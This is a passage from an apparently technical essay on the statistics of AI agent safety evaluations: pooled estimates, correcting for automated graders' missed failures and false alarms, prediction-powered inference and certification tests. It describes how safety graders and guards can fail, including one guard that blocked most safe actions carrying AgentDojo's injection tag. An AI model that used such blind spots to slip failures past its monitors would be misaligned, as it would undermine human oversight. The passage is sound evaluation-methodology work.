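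The model also separated results that a single average would combine. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but it helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Luettgau and colleagues also cite the WAIC comparison as evidence that reasoning effort matters. This is less convincing, because the model that left out reasoning effort was also plain binomial, unlike the best model, and either difference could explain the gap in WAIC.

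HiBayES has a rule that treats two models as equivalent if one's interval lies inside the other's, which is risky for safety tests. For example, if agent A fails 100 of 1,000 scenarios and agent B fails 1 of 10, then with uniform priors A's interval runs from 8% to 12% and B's from 2% to 41%. The rule would call them equivalent, although B's failure rate could be four times A's. Requiring the interval for the difference in failure rates to fall within a set equivalence margin avoids this mistake.

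In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues fitted mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Their estimates of accuracy on the wider population of similar questions were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals.

The mixed models also separated variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question, which an average can't do. Language models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments are valid. Their results varied more between questions in the table task, and more between runs of the same question in the logic task. A designer who wanted a more precise score would therefore benefit more from adding questions to the table task and from repeating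 runs in the logic task.

Keller and colleagues also estimated the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Their estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty that the question writers had assigned. Labels can therefore be poor predictors, so a safety evaluator should check whether risk level explains much of the variation between strata.

None of these examples estimates safety failure rates in small strata, where partial pooling could help most but can also do the most harm. The worked examples show what should happen if the assumptions hold, but there is still no published evidence for this use.

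### The case for simpler methods

Readers can easily check a count and a Wilson interval for each stratum with a calculator. A mixed model requires choices about priors, interactions and distributions, and readers can dispute each one. Milletarì and Kundu calculate standard errors from plain averages without assuming how success rates are distributed, and their method doesn't adjust one stratum's estimate based on another's results.

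The models also take skill to use. Longjohn and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge is hard to express as a probability distribution. The documentation for the *HiBayES* software recommends it only for people who already understand their data and the candidate model. NIST acknowledges that mixed models rely on more assumptions than simple averages but says they offer some ways to check those assumptions.

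A developer could also exploit the sharing of information by adding many easy strata. Suppose these lower the prior mean from 8% to 4% and leave its weight at 25. The estimate for the stratum with 5 failures in 10 then falls from 20% to 17%, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Adding strata can't change an estimate based only on the stratum's own results.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package for small evaluations. It chooses conventional methods over a fully Bayesian approach, but acknowledges that one of its own recommendations on confidence intervals supports Bayesian methods. According to the paper, reporting no uncertainty is a much greater risk than choosing the less ideal method. That is a good argument for simple intervals in routine reports.

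Partial pooling is most useful when there are many small strata and evaluators must decide where to test next, because it makes them less likely to pick strata that look bad only by chance. They can then write new scenarios for the strata that still look bad after pooling. A decision to release an agent for high-risk payments should rest on the results for high-risk payments alone, and if there are only 10 such scenarios, the evaluators need to add more.

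## Errors made by automated graders

The confidence intervals so far assume that the grader is always right about whether a run was safe. A few lines of code that check a payment log are almost always right, but a model that reads transcripts for signs of a data leak may be much less accurate. Its errors bias the estimated failure rate, and adding more scenarios narrows the confidence interval without removing that bias.

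A grader's sensitivity *s* is the share of unsafe runs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate *f* is the share of safe runs that it flags. If the true failure rate is *p*, the share of runs that the grader flags is on average

q = s p + f (1 − p)

With 90% sensitivity and 3% false alarms, the observed rates are:

| True failure rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 4.7% |
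| 10% | 11.7% |
| 20% | 20.4% |
| 50% | 46.5% |

The same grader's estimate is almost exactly right when the true failure rate is 20%, because missed failures and false alarms nearly cancel, but it is more than double the true rate when that rate is 2%. In the 2% stratum, 62% of the flagged runs are false alarms. An agent that never fails would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of completing 299 scenarios without a flag, so it could hardly ever qualify for the claim that its failure rate is below 1%.

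A grader with low sensitivity makes an agent look safer than it is. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that graded conversations with transaction agents found only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. If a grader catches 20% of unsafe runs and raises no false alarms, 299 clean verdicts support an upper bound of 5% on the rate of unsafe runs, compared with 1% for a perfect grader.

Grader errors also affect comparisons between agents. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots and biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within a blind spot. False alarms cancel on average, but the difference between the two rates is multiplied by s − f, which is 0.87 here. An improvement from 2% to 1% therefore appears as a drop from 4.7% to 3.9%. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 8,500 scenarios per agent, compared with 2,316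 for an error-free grader.

### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the equation for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p̂ = (q − f) / (s − f)

An observed 4.74% becomes (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 2%. Evaluators have to estimate *s* and *f* from runs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance for a test of correct answers. For failures it is

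Var(p̂) = [ q(1 − q)/n + p² s(1 − s)/m_u + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m_s ] / (s − f)²

where *n* is the number of graded runs, and *m_u* and *m_s* are the numbers of labelled runs that people judged unsafe and safe. The table shows the standard error for 1,000 independent graded runs and 100 labelled unsafe runs.

| Labelled safe runs | True rate 2% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 2.3 points |
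| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Unlimited | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Perfect grader, no correction needed | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

When the true rate is 2%, most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the grader's false-alarm rate. With 100 labelled safe runs, about one in six corrected estimates would fall below zero.

Correcting a measured rate for a judge's errors can produce a negative estimate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) made this correction for a judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalog. For one catalog, the estimate of the judge's specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate) was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Software often replaces a negative estimate with zero, which can look like proof of safety, so a report should also give the upper end of the interval.

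When a grader flags nothing, the correction gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity, so it can't account for failures the grader missed. In one batch described in *Catching One in Five*, the grader found no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

If the runs come in clusters, the bootstrap can also account for the grader's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole scientific papers and, for each resample, draws new values of sensitivity and specificity to reflect the limited number of labels, then applies the correction. An agent evaluation could resample whole templates in the same way.

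### Error rates differ between strata

A correction that is right on average can be wrong in every stratum. Suppose a grader's false-alarm rate is 1% for calendar runs and 8% for payment runs, but evaluators correct both strata using the overall average of 3%. If the agent fails 2% of the time in both strata and the grader detects 90% of failures, the corrected failure rate is slightly below zero for calendar runs and 7.6% for payment runs.

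Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, found a much larger difference in false alarms. They studied guards, which are models that decide whether to block an agent's next action, the same kind of judgement as grading a run. Their data included 868 actions from AgentDojo that the dataset labelled safe. For 321 of these, the agent's history contained the tag that AgentDojo puts around planted instructions.

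Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 239 of the 321 tagged safe actions (74%) and 2 of the 547 untagged ones (0.4%). The other six guards blocked 4% to 11% of the tagged actions and 0% to 6% of the untagged ones. If evaluators measured Haiku's false alarm rate on ordinary tasks and used that rate to correct its verdicts on attack scenarios, they would estimate a true failure rate of 10% as about 77%, even if Haiku caught every failure.

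The contrast is observational and doesn't show that the tag caused the blocking, because tagged actions also differ in the user's request, the agent's history and the risk involved. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore edited 64 tagged cases, half of them labelled safe, and ran Haiku three times on each version. Replacing the tag with one reading "untrusted external content" lowered the false-alarm rate from 53% to 36%. Giving the tools meaningless names raised it to 76%. Haiku blocked every unsafe action in all versions.

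These edits show that wording alone can change a grader's error rate, but not how much of the 74-point gap comes from the tag, because the new wording still marks the content and makes its source more explicit. GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions barely changed under the same edits, so evaluators need to measure the errors of the grader they use.

### Why high agreement can hide missed failures

Overall agreement with human labels is a poor measure of how well a grader detects rare failures, though evaluators often report it. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a grader that passes every run agrees with a perfect human labeller 99% of the time but has a sensitivity of zero.

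Agreement within one point on a rating scale is even less informative. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents complete authorized tasks that look risky and avoid unauthorized actions in tasks that look routine. A model scores the safety of each run's tool calls from 0 (likely severe risk) to 3 (no material risk), and a score of 2 or more passes.

| Runs compared | Human and model scores within one point |
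|---|---|
| All types of task | 1,924 of 1,989 (96.7%) |
| Disguised harmful tasks | 444 of 477 (93.1%) |
| Openly harmful tasks | 527 of 530 (99.4%) |

When scores within one point of each other count as agreement, a human score of 1 (a fail) counts as agreeing with a model score of 2 (a pass). A model that gave every run a 2 would agree with every human score except 0. If 3% of runs had a human score of 0, this model would reach 97% agreement without distinguishing between runs.

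Scores that differ by two or more points always fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, so the human and model verdicts were opposite in at least 6.9% of the comparisons for disguised harmful tasks. The benchmark's reported failure rates on those tasks are much lower, at 0.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. The grader may be more accurate on these two agents' runs, but the agreement figures can't show whether it is, and they don't separate missed failures from false alarms.

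Human labels have errors too. When two people scored the tool calls of the same run, they gave the same score 91.5% of the time and were within one point 91.7% of the time. Almost all their disagreements were by more than one point, which is large enough to reverse the verdict. Errors in the human labels carry over into any correction based on them, so the runs used for the correction need the same independent double labelling as the scenarios' risk levels.

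### Choosing runs for people to label

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 10 points takes about 35 unsafe runs. If the agent fails 2% of the time, people would have to label about 1,750 random runs to find that many. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 3% to within 1 point takes about 1,120 safe runs. Few evaluators can label this many runs in each of 24 strata.

They can save labels by using the grader's verdicts to choose the runs. Suppose 1,000 runs include 20 unsafe ones. The grader flags 18 of those and 29 safe runs, 47 in all. People label all 47 flagged runs and a random 200 of the 953 unflagged ones. The estimated failure rate is then

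(47/1,000) × unsafe share of labelled flagged runs + (953/1,000) × unsafe share of labelled unflagged runs

With 247 labels, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Labelling 247 randomly chosen runs gives a standard error of 0.9 points, and labelling all 1,000 gives 0.4.

The unflagged sample is the only source of information about missed failures. In this example, it has a 62% chance of containing neither of the two missed failures. The estimated failure rate is then 1.8%, but by the rule of three there could still be about 14 failures among the other unflagged runs. If the sample contains one missed failure, that failure represents 953/200, or about 4.8, runs. The estimated sensitivity is then 18/22.8, or 79%, whereas the unweighted labels would give 18/19, or 95%.

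Many graders give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so evaluators can divide the runs into bands by score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on human preferences between answers and on whether cited evidence supported an answer. They recommend starting with ten bands, having people label the same share of each, and weighting each band's average human label by the band's size. In their main comparisons, using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

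Labelling a larger share of some bands than of others reduced the error in some datasets but increased it when the judge was confident but people's verdicts varied. The case for unequal shares is stronger in safety tests with rare failures, because few runs are flagged and their true status is uncertain. In the example, labelling the same share of each group would cover only 12 of the 47 flagged runs and raise the standard error to about 0.8 points.

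Evaluators can also measure a grader's sensitivity by adding known failures, such as runs from an older, less safe agent. If these are more blatant than the current agent's failures, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many automatic verdicts with a few human ones without estimating sensitivity or false alarms. It takes the grader's failure rate over all runs and subtracts the grader's average error on a random labelled sample:

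p̂ = q̂ − average of (grader's verdict − human verdict)

The grader and the human reviewers each score a run 1 if they judge it unsafe and 0 if they judge it safe. Suppose the grader flags 4.7% of 5,000 runs as unsafe. In a random sample of 500 of the 5,000 runs, the grader flags 24 (4.8%) and the reviewers find 10 unsafe (2.0%). The estimated unsafe rate for all 5,000 runs is 4.7% − (4.8% − 2.0%) = 1.9%.

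A refinement, PPI++, adjusts how much the grader counts:

p̂ = human rate in the sample + λ (grader's rate in all runs − grader's rate in the sample)

PPI++ reduces to the human estimate alone when λ is 0 and to ordinary PPI when λ is 1. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts track the human ones. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for yes-or-no verdicts in this setting.

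Their formulas give these standard errors for the grader with 90% sensitivity and 3% false alarms, 500 random human labels and an unlimited number of graded runs:

| Method | True rate 2% | True rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.63 points | 1.79 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.90 points | 1.04 points |
| PPI | 0.78 points | 0.94 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.51 points | 0.90 points |

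At a 20% failure rate, every method that uses the grader is far more precise than human labels alone. At 2%, Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI are less precise than human labels alone, because the grader's false alarms outnumber the failures. PPI++ avoids this by reducing the grader's weight, λ, to about 0.38, though estimating λ from a few failures adds noise.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, apply PPI++ within each stratum and combine the results with the stratum weights:

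P̂ = Σ_h w_h [ ȳ_h + λ_h ( q̂_h − q̂_h,lab ) ]

Here ȳ_h is the human failure rate in the labelled sample from stratum *h*, q̂_h is the grader's failure rate in all runs from that stratum, and q̂_h,lab is the grader's failure rate in the labelled sample. A separate λ for each stratum lets evaluators give the grader a large weight for calendars, if it is accurate there, and almost none for payments. In large samples, the pooled estimate is at least as precise as unstratified PPI++. But ten labels are too few to estimate a useful λ for one stratum, so evaluators with many small strata may have to share λ among similar ones.

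PPI requires labelled runs that represent the runs in the test. Suppose half the labelled runs are unsafe because the evaluators added known failures, and the grader underestimates the failure rate in that set by 3.5 points. If the true failure rate in the test is 2%, ordinary PPI then estimates 8.2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 2%, because it uses the labelled runs only to estimate the grader's separate error rates on safe and unsafe runs. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

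That advantage lasts only while the grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of labels for several models requires the same assumption. If a new agent leaks data more subtly than the old one, the old sensitivity figure will be too high and the corrected failure rate too low.

### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect grader

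*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a tolerance *α*. The test starts by assuming that the failure rate is at least *α*, and limits the chance of wrongly certifying such a model to a chosen level, such as 5%.

Evaluators estimate *s* and *f* from a small set of human labels and convert the tolerance into the rate that the grader would report at that limit:

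α′ = f + (s − f) α

They then certify the model only if the grader's observed rate is below

c = α′ − 1.645 √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α² s(1 − s)/m_u + (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/m_s )

The square root includes the uncertainty from the human labels, so fewer labels make the test stricter.

Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the grader has judged 10,000 runs. With 1,000 human labels, 20 of them unsafe, the flagged rate expected at the tolerance (α′) is 7.35%, and the highest flagged rate that passes (*c*) is 6.2%. If an agent's true failure rate is 2%, the grader flags about 4.7% of its runs, so it passes comfortably. With only 100 labels, two of them unsafe, *c* drops to 4.1% and the same agent would probably fail, even with 10,000 graded runs.

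Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot answers. It kept wrongful certification at about 5%. With an accurate judge, it certified good models considerably more often than a test based on human labels alone. PPI usually did better still, but no method matched a version of the test given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues claim in the abstract that the method controls wrongful certification in finite samples, but their theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. They also warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare.

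They also derive the condition under which the grader helps. If the tolerance is close to the true failure rate *p*, it is approximately

(s − f)² > [ p s(1 − s) + (1 − p) f(1 − f) ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

For the grader with 90% sensitivity and 3% false alarms, this requires a failure rate above about 4.4%. At a failure rate of 2%, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1.4%. Lee and colleagues derive the same condition for estimating a rate. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met it, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

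For a high-risk stratum with a stricter tolerance, certifying a failure rate below 1% with the same 1,000 labels and 10,000 graded runs requires the grader to report a failure rate below 2.9%. An agent that never fails would average 3.0% because of false alarms, so it would miss this threshold more often than not. Evaluators would do better to have people check 299 runs, or to replace the grader with a direct check of the payment log.
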